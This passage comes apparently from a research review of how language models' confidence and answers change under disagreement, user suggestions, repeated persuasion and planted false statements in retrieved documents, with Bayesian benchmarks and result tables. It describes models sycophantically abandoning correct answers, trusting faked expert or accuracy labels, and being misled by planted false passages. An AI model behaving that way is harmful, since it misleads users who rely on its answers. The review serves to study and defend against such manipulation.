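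Formento and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using film reviews, news articles and StrategyQA. Compared with SSPAttack, the best earlier method that works from answers alone, it changed more answers, used fewer queries and kept the text closer to the original. It did so even though the models' confidence was imperfectly calibrated, because the attack needs only a percentage that tends to fall as the model comes closer to changing its answer.

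Hiding the percentage would not reliably stop such an attack, because anyone who can write a prompt can ask the model for it. Better calibration might even help the attacker, because it is easier to tell which wording changes are working when the percentage closely tracks the model's chance of being right.

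## How one disagreement or piece of advice changes confidence

Anyone can try to change a model's confidence by disagreeing with its answer, without searching for the right words. The disagreement may be real evidence, so judging whether the model overreacts requires a standard for how much its confidence should fall.

### How far confidence should move

Suppose a question has two options and a model has confidence $p$ in its answer. An adviser who is right with probability $r$, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, picks the other option. Bayes' rule gives the model's new confidence in its original answer:

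$$p' = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)\,r}.$$

If a model is 0.80 confident in an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 0.63. If the same adviser agrees, its confidence should rise to 0.90. An adviser who is right half the time provides no information, so confidence should stay at 0.80. The model should switch answers only if its new confidence is below one half, which happens only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's original confidence.

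A disagreement should lower the model's confidence more when a question has more answer options, because a wrong adviser is less likely to land on any particular wrong answer. If there are four options and the adviser's errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the model's confidence should fall from 0.80 to 0.57. If the adviser tends to make the same mistakes as the model, a disagreement should have less effect. Suppose the two-option adviser is right on 80% of the questions the model gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. The adviser's overall accuracy is still 70%, but a disagreement should now lower the model's confidence only to 0.73.

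### A test with an imaginary adviser

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, compared language models with this standard. They asked the models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They measured confidence from the token probabilities of the letters labelling the two options, after temperature scaling.

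In a second prompt, the researchers told the model about another language model that had trained on the same dataset and was right on a stated share of the questions, from 50% to 100%. This adviser had picked the same option, picked the other one, or had its answer blanked out. The researchers invented the adviser and chose its answer and accuracy, which let them calculate the ideal confidence for every question.

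The second prompt either showed the model its own first answer or replaced it with "xx". A model's only record of that answer is the text in its prompt, so hiding it shows how the model responds to advice without access to its first answer. Nobody could run this test on people, because they remember their answers. The two displays, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy made 36 conditions. Gemma 3 12B, the main model, answered 2,000 questions in each.

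Overall, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden from it and in 13.1% when the answer was visible. After contrary advice, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. It never changed its answer when it could see it and received no contrary advice.

The over- and underconfidence scores below are the average amount by which the model's final confidence in its first answer exceeds the Bayesian ideal, so a negative score means too little confidence. The last two rows, measured with the first answer hidden, show the actual change in confidence divided by the ideal change.

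| | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, first answer hidden | +0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| No advice, first answer visible | +0.210 | +0.144 | +0.136 |
| Agreement, first answer hidden | +0.051 | +0.027 | −0.015 |
| Agreement, first answer visible | +0.090 | +0.069 | +0.047 |
| Disagreement, first answer hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Disagreement, first answer visible | +0.086 | +0.007 | −0.250 |
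| Actual fall ÷ ideal fall after disagreement | 2.58 | 3.40 | 2.44 |
| Actual rise ÷ ideal rise after agreement | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.08 |

Gemma 3 12B's confidence almost exactly matched the ideal when it was given no advice and its first answer was hidden, so the two-prompt format alone did not distort it. GPT-4o's confidence was already 0.154 too low in that condition, about half its shortfall after disagreement.

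All three models responded to agreement roughly as they should have but overreacted to disagreement. For the model at 0.80 and the contrary adviser who is right 70% of the time, the ideal fall in confidence is 0.17. A fall 2.58 times as large would leave confidence at about 0.37, and the model would switch to an answer it should still have considered less likely. This is only an illustration, because 2.58 is an average over many starting points and adviser accuracies. It could not apply to an adviser who is right 90% of the time, because the model's confidence would fall below zero.

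### Stubborn and easily shaken

The same model can be too confident in one condition and too easily swayed in another because two separate biases act on it. The first is that seeing its own answer raises its confidence, even though that answer is not new evidence. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar tendency in people. The second is that the model lowers its confidence too much when it is contradicted.

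They ran three further experiments to find out what causes this bias. The first showed that the model was not just copying the displayed answer. On a task so easy that the model always got it right, choosing which of two numbers was even, they replaced its visible first answer with the wrong one. The model departed from the displayed answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the display was accurate. In the second experiment, the bias also appeared with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, so it does not depend on text in the prompt outweighing knowledge from training. In the third, the bias disappeared when they told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model. The rates of change were then 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. The bias therefore seems to depend on the model treating the answer as its own.

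In an ordinary chat, the model's earlier answer stays in the conversation, so when a user objects, the model both gains confidence from seeing its answer and overreacts to the disagreement. In the two Gemma models, these biases roughly cancelled, partly by luck, and average confidence after a disagreement ended up near the ideal. After the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer, Gemma 3 12B still overreacted to disagreement by a factor of 2.0. In GPT-4o, the reaction to disagreement was much stronger than the boost, and the model changed its answer in 83.8% of cases even when it could see that answer.

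A model is also less likely to switch answers when it starts out more confident, and the chance of switching drops sharply around a certain level of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B on 10,000 questions per condition, with its first answer hidden, and found the initial confidence above which it kept that answer more often than not.

| Stated accuracy of the contrary adviser | Confidence needed to resist, ideal | Confidence needed to resist, observed |
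|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Below these confidence levels the model nearly always switched its answer, and above them it quickly became unlikely to switch. The first row matters most, because an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50% is no better than a coin flip. Some of the switching there must be random variation, since the model sometimes gave a different answer with no advice. But that variation declined steadily as confidence rose, with no threshold. When the adviser's stated accuracy was above 70%, the model switched almost every time. An adversary can claim any accuracy, and the model has no way to check.

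The other models fit the pattern less closely. OpenAI's o1-preview also changed its answer less often when it could see it (18.1% of the time, against 42.6% when the answer was hidden), but its token probabilities were not available. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model could not use the advice and changed its answer more often after agreement than after disagreement.

Kumaran and colleagues released these figures in a July 2025 preprint, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the paper in 2026. Later work on other models supports the finding that models give their own first view too little weight. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how probable various answers were to a model before and after a message proposed one of them. If $v$ is the proposed answer and $y$ any other, they describe the result as

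$$\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(v)}{p_{\text{after}}(y)} = w\,\log\frac{p_{\text{before}}(v)}{p_{\text{before}}(y)} + \text{push from the message}.$$

A Bayesian reasoner has $w = 1$ however much it trusts the source, because trust affects only the push. In nine open models from the Llama, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, $w$ was between 0.20 and 0.65 on multi-step arithmetic. At $w = 0.5$, a model that favoured its own answer by 100 to 1 acts as if it had favoured it by 10 to 1. In all nine models, $w$ was lower when the proposal arrived as tool output than when it came from a user.

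Both sets of results use token probabilities, and stated confidence may respond differently. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and stated their confidence, then decided in a separate prompt whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. When models stated their confidence by choosing among ten labelled levels, AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for the decision than for correctness across eight combinations of model and dataset. Token probability showed little or no such difference in seven of the eight. If stated confidence mostly reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer, an objection might lower it even when the evidence for the answer has not changed. This is a conjecture, because the experiment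 did not include objections.

### Suggestions from users

People often suggest an answer before the model has given one. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) added such suggestions to 3,900 questions from the benchmarks BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, and to tasks where the model forecast how an unfinished conversation would end, for instance whether both sides of a negotiation would be satisfied. They varied how often the suggestion was right and whether the simulated user claimed to be 20% sure, claimed to be 80% sure or gave no figure.

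Wrong suggestions from users reduced forecasting accuracy from 61.9% to 16.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 55.3% to 34.3% for Qwen2 72B. Llama's accuracy fell less in question answering, from 58.2% to 41.8%. In a sample of Qwen2's forecasts, only 1.5% of the explanations mentioned the user's suggestion.

A user's stated doubt made surprisingly little difference. Qwen2's forecasting accuracy was 37.9% when the user suggested a wrong answer and claimed to be 20% certain, and 35.1% when the user claimed to be 80% certain. The questions had yes-or-no answers, so a suggestion that is right 20% of the time is evidence for the opposite answer. By the Bayesian standard, wrong suggestions made with 20% certainty should have made the models more accurate.

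Sicilia and colleagues then asked how well the models' confidence predicted their errors. They used a figure stated on a scale of 1 to 10 and the token probability of the answer, and converted each into a probability of being right by Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve with two adjustable numbers:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha Z + \beta,$$

where $Z$ is the raw confidence measure and $P$ the resulting probability. Surprisingly, the Brier score, for which lower is better, mostly improved when users made suggestions, even when every suggestion was wrong. These are the scores for token probability:

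| Share of suggestions that were right | 0% | 25% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, without suggestion | 0.286 | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.276 |
| Forecasting, with suggestion | 0.186 | 0.238 | 0.219 | 0.142 |
| Question answering, without suggestion | 0.234 | 0.233 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| Question answering, with suggestion | 0.234 | 0.239 | 0.201 | 0.157 |

The Brier score can improve even when a model's answers get much worse, because one of its terms measures how unpredictable the outcomes are. If a model is right on a share $q$ of the questions, that term equals $q(1-q)$, which is largest when the model is right half the time. Llama's accuracy in forecasting fell from 61.9% to 16.6%, which reduced the term from 0.236 to 0.138. A model that follows users who are always wrong is almost always wrong itself, so its errors are easy to predict.

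The comparison also makes the suggestions look more helpful than they are. The researchers fitted one curve to questions with and without suggestions, so it fit neither group well. Without a suggestion, the forecasting score was as high as 0.286, worse than the 0.25 from stating 50% every time. Like temperature scaling, the curve can also fail if an adversary starts making false suggestions after it is fitted.

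SyRoUP, the correction that Sicilia and colleagues propose, lets the curve depend on what the user did. It sorts conversations into four groups: no suggestion, a suggestion without a confidence figure, one with low confidence and one with high confidence. Each group $k$ gets its own adjustment to both numbers:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = (\alpha + a_k)Z + (\beta + b_k).$$

If a model tends to be wrong after a hesitant suggestion, for example, $b_k$ for that group will be negative and will lower $P$.

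The researchers scored each method by the share of variation in correctness that its confidence explains, where 0% is no better than always stating the average accuracy. When users' own confidence was calibrated, so that those who said they were 80% sure were right 80% of the time, SyRoUP scored 5.0% on forecasting with token probabilities, compared with −0.6% for ordinary Platt scaling. For users who were right half the time whatever they claimed, SyRoUP scored 0.2%, and for stated confidence it did slightly worse than Platt scaling. In question answering, it raised the score from 2.0% to 13.1% when all suggestions were right, but only from 6.5% to 7.3% when all were wrong. SyRoUP therefore helps most with honest users who can judge how likely they are to be right. Someone who confidently suggests wrong answers would get the same adjustment as other confident users, even if those users are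 usually right.

### Abandoning confident answers

An answer that a model gives up under pressure may have been a guess, or the model may have been nearly certain of it. Aranya and Desai (2026), in *To Agree or To Be Right?*, built this difference into a measure of sycophancy for models that answer questions about medical images. For each question $i$, they recorded the confidence $c_i$ from the probability of the first token of the model's answer. They then challenged the answer in three separate conversations, each time proposing a false label. One challenge cited a senior radiologist, another a unanimous panel of five radiologists, and the third current professional guidelines. With $N$ questions, the score is

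$$\text{CCS} = \frac{1}{3N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\text{3 challenges}} c_i\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the model changed its answer}].$$

The score is 0 if the model never gives way and 1 if it always gives way after being fully confident. The table shows results for six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on VQA-RAD, a set of 451 radiology questions. The last column is the score divided by the share of challenges that succeeded.

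| | Mean confidence before the challenge | Challenges resisted | CCS | Mean confidence in abandoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0.914 | 0.0% | 0.915 | 0.915 |
| MedGemma | 0.943 | 2.7% | 0.918 | 0.943 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.755 | 0.6% | 0.751 | 0.756 |
| LLaVA-Med | 0.786 | 13.9% | 0.675 | 0.784 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.602 | 5.0% | 0.575 | 0.605 |
| IDEFICS2 | 0.833 | 30.3% | 0.554 | 0.795 |

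The most confident models were among those that changed their answers most often when challenged, so high confidence on an unchallenged question did not indicate that a model would keep its answer. Within a single model the relationship is less clear, because four of the six resisted too rarely for their confidence to make a visible difference. The answers IDEFICS2 kept had an average confidence of about 0.92, compared with 0.80 for those it abandoned, which is consistent with the link Kumaran and colleagues found between initial confidence and switching. In LLaVA-Med the two averages were almost the same.

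In the table, MedVLM-R1 and MedGemma gave way at nearly the same rate, but MedVLM-R1 has a far better score because it was less confident to begin with. A developer could improve a model's score just by lowering its confidence everywhere, so the score is hard to interpret without the resistance rate.

Aranya and Desai say the models had first answered the challenged questions correctly. But on SLAKE, another of their three datasets, all the published resistance rates are multiples of 0.2%, as one would expect if they had counted all 500 questions for every model. Some of the abandoned answers may therefore have been wrong from the start. The experiment also used only one challenge per conversation, so it did not test persuasion over several turns.

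### When deferring is reasonable

A model that abandons its answer when told that five radiologists disagree may be doing the right thing. Suppose each radiologist is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, independently of the others. If all five agree, the odds for their answer are $4^5$, or 1,024 to 1. A model with 0.91 confidence in its own answer puts the odds for that answer at about 10 to 1, so if it believes that the panel exists, its confidence should drop to about 1%. Aranya and Desai count the change as a failure because the proposed label was false, but the model's mistake would be believing the user's report of the panel.

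Whether deferring to users improves accuracy also depends on the task. Averaging Sicilia and colleagues' results for right and wrong suggestions gives the expected accuracy with users who are right half the time. In question answering, such users would raise Mixtral 8x22B's accuracy from 55.0% to 66.7% and Gemma 2 9B's from 59.2% to 64.4%. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, so a user who is right half the time does far better than chance. On the yes-or-no forecasts, the same user does no better than chance, and following the suggestions would lower Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 61.9% to 54.8%.

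Kawada and Kellis found that the effect of advice depends as much on the model's own ability as on the adviser's. On problems a model could almost never solve, showing it a wrong answer close to the right one raised its success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems it would usually have solved, such an answer cut its success rate from 76.3% to 22.4%. They also considered a source that is right 80% of the time and whose wrong answers are all close to the right one, using problems of intermediate difficulty for each model. Always consulting this source lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 points compared with consulting it only when it helps, while never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points. Training a model to ignore its users would therefore make it less accurate in cases like this.

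A test that only records whether a model changed a right answer after someone objected cannot separate reasonable deference from error, because a sensible reasoner would sometimes do the same. Changing the label on the source while keeping its message fixed shows how much the label affects the model. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), a human and another language model gave conflicting advice. Among cases where the tested model changed its answer, calling the human an expert rather than a friend multiplied the odds that it moved toward the human's advice by about 14. But as *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) points out, an expert label can be good evidence, and how much weight it deserves depends on how reliable such experts are at the task. Kawada and Kellis found that models accepted a wrong number more readily from a user who claimed to have read it off a calculator than from one who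 gave it as a belief. Users can easily fake such labels, so anyone who can write the message can exploit this trust.

Kumaran and colleagues told the models how accurate the adviser was, which sets in advance how much they should defer. An adviser who is right 50% of the time deserves no deference, so any extra switching is an error. This standard assumes that the models believed the stated accuracy, but doubting it should have made them defer less than the ideal, and they deferred more.

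In the clearest test, the model checks the suggestion itself. Kawada and Kellis gave twelve models logic puzzles in which a solution is valid only if it satisfies every condition on a list. They asked each model separately to judge a proposed solution and to solve the puzzle with that proposal in view. When solving the puzzles, each model adopted between 93% and 100% of the invalid proposals it had correctly rejected as a judge. Trust in the source cannot justify this, because a solution that breaks a condition is wrong no matter who proposes it.

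## Confidence over repeated persuasion

A user whose first objection fails can object again, and each new turn starts from a conversation that already contains the earlier arguments and usually the model's own replies. By the Bayesian standard, repetition should change very little. If an adviser who is right 70% of the time has lowered a model's confidence from 80% to 63%, it should stay at 63% when the adviser repeats the opinion. If the model treated each repetition as an independent opinion, its confidence would fall to 42%, then 24%, then 12%. The model's own replies can also shift its position. If it concedes that the user may have a point, it generates its next answer from text that includes that concession.

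Calibration can deteriorate after a single persuasive message. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, calculated expected calibration error (ECE) separately for each turn. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, one persuasive message raised the ECE of token probability from 0.064 to 0.264 and the ECE of stated confidence from 0.220 to 0.417. For Gemma 2 9B, the ECE of token probability rose less, from 0.102 to 0.155.

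### How long answers last

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested six models with up to four persuasive messages per question. The yes-or-no questions came from BoolQ (general knowledge), PubMedQA (medical research) and LatentHatred (whether a post contains implicit hate speech). GPT-4o wrote the messages and could invent facts. Each conversation used one of four appeals: repeating the false claim, arguing for it, citing credible-sounding sources or playing on emotion.

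After each message, the researchers asked the original question in a side prompt and read the answer from the probability of the first token. They kept this exchange out of the conversation so it couldn't influence later turns. The side prompt also detects when a model rejects the argument in its reply but would now answer the question differently. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed the same through all four messages.

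| | BoolQ | PubMedQA | LatentHatred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

The two Qwen models show that larger models were not reliably more resistant. GPT-4o-mini may have had an advantage, because the researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o, a close relative, answered with at least 95% confidence. Each tactic's effect also depended on the model. Claiming authority over the model raised Mistral 7B's resistance on BoolQ from 8.9% to 27.4%, while a system prompt that gave the model low self-esteem lowered GPT-4o-mini's resistance by 19.2 points on average.

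*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* tested nine newer reasoning models with eight challenges in random order, including simple doubt, rudeness, claims of expertise and suggestions of a wrong answer. Eight of the nine were more consistent than GPT-4o on a score that penalises early errors most. GPT-5.1 kept its right answer throughout on 545 of 578 questions. The exception was Claude 4.5, which did so on only 317 of 664, although it had the highest accuracy before the challenges. On 94 questions it switched between right and wrong at least three times, so whether its final answer was right depended partly on when the user stopped.

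Whether a model's earlier answer helps it resist a user's wrong assertion depends on the model. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five models that reason about images, asserting a wrong answer either with the question or after the model had answered. Grok 4.2 Reasoning adopted the wrong answer 36.9% of the time when it came with the question, but only 10.8% when it came later. This fits the finding by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues that models hold on to answers they can see are their own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead adopted the wrong answer more often when it came later, 51.2% of the time against 40.1%. On yes-or-no questions about pathology images, the share of Claude's reasoning chains that contained concessions to the user rose from 76.4% to 95.7%.

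Pressure seems to cause wrong answers largely by changing the model's reasoning. Islam and colleagues took questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure they tested, and replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had produced before the pressure. They left the user's false claim in the prompt. The replacement restored the right answer on 79.2% of the mathematics problems but only 31.4% of the pathology questions. Answers that need a long derivation apparently depend more on the reasoning than answers the model can read off the image.

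Elaborate persuasion is often unnecessary. In the same study, stating the wrong answer with the question worked 57.9% of the time, compared with 45.1% for a claim of authority. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* found that suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge for every model, while claims of expertise were generally the least effective. In *Not One Belief*, stating a wrong answer turned 77 of Qwen2.5-7B's 200 trivia answers from right to wrong, and objecting without naming an alternative turned 71. Templates that combined an objection with a wrong answer turned only 30.

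### Asking for a confidence score

People who reflect on how sure they are tend to hold their views more firmly, so Huang and colleagues tested whether the same applies to models. In a second run, they asked for a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer. Average resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by 18.7 points on average, and Qwen 2.5-7B's resistance on LatentHatred dropped from 61.1% to 4.9%. But Llama 3.2-3B mostly became more resistant, and so did Mistral 7B on two of the three question sets.

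The effect can reverse within one model. In the main experiment, asking for a score raised Mistral 7B's resistance on BoolQ from 8.9% to 45.2%. When the researchers retested the unmodified model as a baseline for fine-tuning, asking for a score lowered resistance from 58.6% to 20.3%. The retest used fewer questions, drawn from those on which models had given way before, so resistance should have started lower than in the main experiment, but it started far higher. The researchers used a commercial service for the main experiment and their own server for fine-tuning, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

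Huang and colleagues offer three explanations without testing them. One is that giving a score brings out doubts the model would otherwise not express. Such doubts could build up over several turns only if the scores stayed in the conversation, but the design kept the side questions out of it. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* added confidence scores to GPT-5.1's conversation history to try to make the model steadier. The model gave the right answer in 98.5% of follow-ups without scores, 98.3% or 98.4% with scores based on its token probabilities, and 98.9% with random scores between 50% and 100%. These differences are tiny, but if seeing its own low confidence made a model give in, the random scores should have lowered its accuracy somewhat.

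Another explanation is that stated confidence is only weakly connected to whatever keeps an answer stable. That could explain why giving a confidence score offers no protection, but not why resistance to persuasion falls.

The third explanation is that producing a score interferes with the main task. This fits the results best, because a change of format could easily help one model and hurt another. The model had to return a single word in the first run and an answer with a score in the second, so the format changed along with the request for confidence. In Obadinma and Zhu's tests, random words in the prompt had a similar effect on Llama-3-8B's answers. Asking for an irrelevant number instead of a confidence score would show how much of the effect comes from format alone. Whatever the cause, asking a model for its confidence may change its answers.

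### Training models to resist

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on 400 conversations in which a model had abandoned a correct answer, and tested it on 100 others. For comparison, they gave the unmodified models a system prompt telling them to keep correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments. The figures are again the percentage of answers that the models kept, averaged over question sets and tactics.

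| | No defence | System prompt | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned and asked for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 | 30.5 |

The system prompt produced most of the gain in GPT-4o-mini and worked far better than fine-tuning in Llama 3.3-70B. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, but for the open models they used QLoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Llama's poor results may be due to the training method as much as the model. Mistral's gain is also uncertain, because the paper's detailed results average about 49% without a defence, not 35.7%.

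A bigger problem is that the test used only false claims. The researchers checked that fine-tuning preserved most of the models' accuracy before persuasion, but not whether the models would still accept a valid correction. GPT-4o-mini's 98.6% could therefore reflect better judgement or a tendency to reject any challenge to its answers.

### Confidence when the answer changes

A model that gives in to pressure may become confident in its new answer. Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, measured this with a single false claim rather than a long conversation. They asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a supposed expert's claim that a particular wrong option was correct. For models that provided token probabilities, they recorded how much the probabilities of the correct and asserted answers changed.

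| | Gave the asserted answer | Probability of true answer | Probability of asserted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | 94.0% | −0.331 | +0.652 |
| GPT-4 | 80.3% | −0.507 | +0.688 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 44.0% | −0.173 | +0.315 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | −0.047 | +0.058 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.2% | −0.011 | +0.023 |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 7.6% | −0.034 | +0.043 |

The asserted answer gained more probability than the true one lost because the other wrong options lost probability too. GPT-4's confidence averaged 94.8% in the false answers it accepted, compared with 86.9% in its right answers. A check that flags low confidence would have missed most of those errors. The sizes of the shifts are not strictly comparable between models, because Celebi and colleagues applied a different temperature to each, from 1 to 5, and a higher temperature shrinks the shifts. But GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 had similar temperatures,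 so the contrast between them is probably real. GPT-5 gave the asserted answer only 3.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 10.8%, but the study has no usable confidence data for either.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in conversation. In 23.7% of the Llama 3.1 8B conversations where token probability rose after the persuasive message, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

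Opposing arguments can also leave a model more confident in its original position, at least when its task is to defend that position. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) asked models to state their chance of winning throughout a debate. When a model debated a copy of itself, the average rose from 64.1% in the opening round to 75.2% in the closing round. The two sides' chances should add up to 100%, so the average should have stayed at 50%. Telling the models that their chance was 50% corrected the starting average, but it still rose to 57.1%.

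Some change in confidence might come from the length of a conversation alone. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested this by asking three models to elaborate on their answers over five turns, without disagreeing with them. Average stated confidence fell by 3.2 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6, and rose by 0.7 in GPT-5.2 and 0.1 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stated confidence did not change on factual questions. Claude's drop came almost entirely from open-ended questions, where its confidence fell by 9.4 points.

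As a control, this suggests that conversation length alone does not reduce confidence in factual answers. It is a weak control because each model answered only 15 questions, five of them factual, and confidence on the factual ones was already near 100%. One of the follow-ups also asked what the model was least confident about, which is not a neutral question. The calibration results are even less reliable, because GPT-5.2's ECE went from 0.355 to 0.196, 0.484, 0.059 and 0.629 over the five turns, and the open-ended questions had no single correct answer to measure accuracy against.

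Other models' stated confidence changes even when the user doesn't disagree. *Not One Belief* found that Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell by about 10 points when the user merely repeated the question or agreed with the answer. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) found that common confidence measures were also poorly calibrated in dialogues that gradually supplied useful clues. A change in confidence over a conversation therefore doesn't prove that the model was persuaded.

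### Falling confidence as a warning

Huang and colleagues report that stated confidence falls gradually before an answer changes, and suggest that this fall could serve as an early warning. It is useful as a warning only if it comes before the change and is larger than any fall in answers that never change. The table uses their detailed results to check this, comparing average confidence on the 0-to-5 scale for answers that changed at the third message and answers that never changed. The "before" figure was recorded after the second message, when the answers in the first group were still right.

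| | Changed at third message: start → before | After the change | Never changed: start → same point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.21 → 3.70 | 3.91 | 4.56 → 4.50 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 4.64 → 4.34 | 3.72 | 4.63 → 4.69 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.88 → 4.51 | 4.23 | 4.91 → 4.51 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.74 → 3.75 | 4.82 | 3.96 → 3.60 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 4.42 → 4.50 | 4.61 | 4.55 → 4.73 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 3.97 → 4.25 | 4.03 | 2.85 → 3.13 |

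In GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5-72B, a drop in confidence gave warning that the answer was about to change. In Mistral 7B, confidence fell just as much when the model kept its answer. In the other three models, confidence did not fall before the answer changed, and in one of them, Llama 3.2-3B, it fell only when the model kept its answer. GPT-4o-mini's confidence partly recovered after it adopted the wrong answer, so a monitor that missed the drop would then record higher confidence. Some of these groups are small, with only 34 answers for Llama 3.2-3B.

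Most changes also come too early for a trend to appear. Across the six models, 61.8% of the answers that changed did so at the first message and another 29.4% at the second. GPT-4o-mini is again the most favourable case, with only 19.4% of its changes at the first message.

A model's confidence before any pressure only weakly predicts whether its answer will change. In four of the six models Huang and colleagues tested, answers that never changed started with higher confidence than those that changed at the first message, but in the other two they started with lower confidence. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), a study of debates among several models, reports average starting confidence of 97.4% for answers that stayed the same and between 96.4% and 96.7% for those that changed. Confidence varied far more across individual answers than this gap of about one point.

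Flagging low-confidence answers as likely to change would raise many false alarms. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* sorted 579 right answers into thirds by token-based confidence and found that 9.3% of the lowest third changed, against 6.7% and 6.2% of the other two. Flagging the lowest third would raise 193 alarms, about 175 of them false, and miss 25 of the 43 changes. Even a much better signal would raise mostly false alarms late in a conversation, when few of the remaining right answers are about to change. In Huang and colleagues' data, GPT-4o-mini still held 2,406 right answers after three messages, and the fourth changed 124 of them. An alarm that caught 70% of those changes and went off for only 20% of the other answers would be right 87 times and wrong 456 times.

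Some false alarms would occur when the user is helping. In *Not One Belief*, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell by an average of 17 points when the user pushed a wrong answer. It fell by 15 when the user supplied the right one, even though accuracy rose to 84.5%. An operator who responded to the alarm by telling the model to keep its answer would block many good corrections.

P(True) separated these cases better. It fell by an average of 0.26 when the user pushed a wrong answer and hardly changed when the user supplied the right one. Where the answer went from right to wrong, it fell by 0.85. Its AUROC was 0.86 after persuasion, against 0.73 for stated confidence and 0.63 for token probability. But these are measurements after the change, so they show that P(True) can help identify a bad new answer, not that it can predict one. Falling stated confidence has worked as a predictor only in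 some models, and only for answers that survive the first message or two.

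## False statements in documents and prompts

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages in web pages, company files or the output of other software and places them in the prompt before the user's question. This gives the language model newer and more specialised facts than it learned in training, but other people can write the pages it reads. They can plant a false statement there without any hidden instructions, so a detector that looks for injected instructions would miss it.

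### What a document should do to confidence

Bayes' rule applies to documents as it does to advisers. Suppose a model is 80% sure of one of two options and reads a document that supports the other. Its confidence in the first option should fall to 17% if such documents are right 95% of the time, but only to 73% if they are right 60% of the time.

An adversary changes this calculation without changing how the document looks. If someone planted a false answer in 30% of the pages on a topic, a page that would otherwise be right 95% of the time would be right only 66.5% of the time. A model with reason to expect this should still be 67% sure of its own answer after a page disagrees with it.

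Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, set out five conditions for how uncertainty should respond to a document:

- It should fall if the document supports the answer the model had already given.
- It should rise if the model keeps an answer that the document contradicts.
- It should be lower after the model drops a contradicted answer for one the document supports.
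- It should be higher after the model drops a supported answer for one the document contradicts.
- It should stay about the same if the document is unrelated and the answer does not change.

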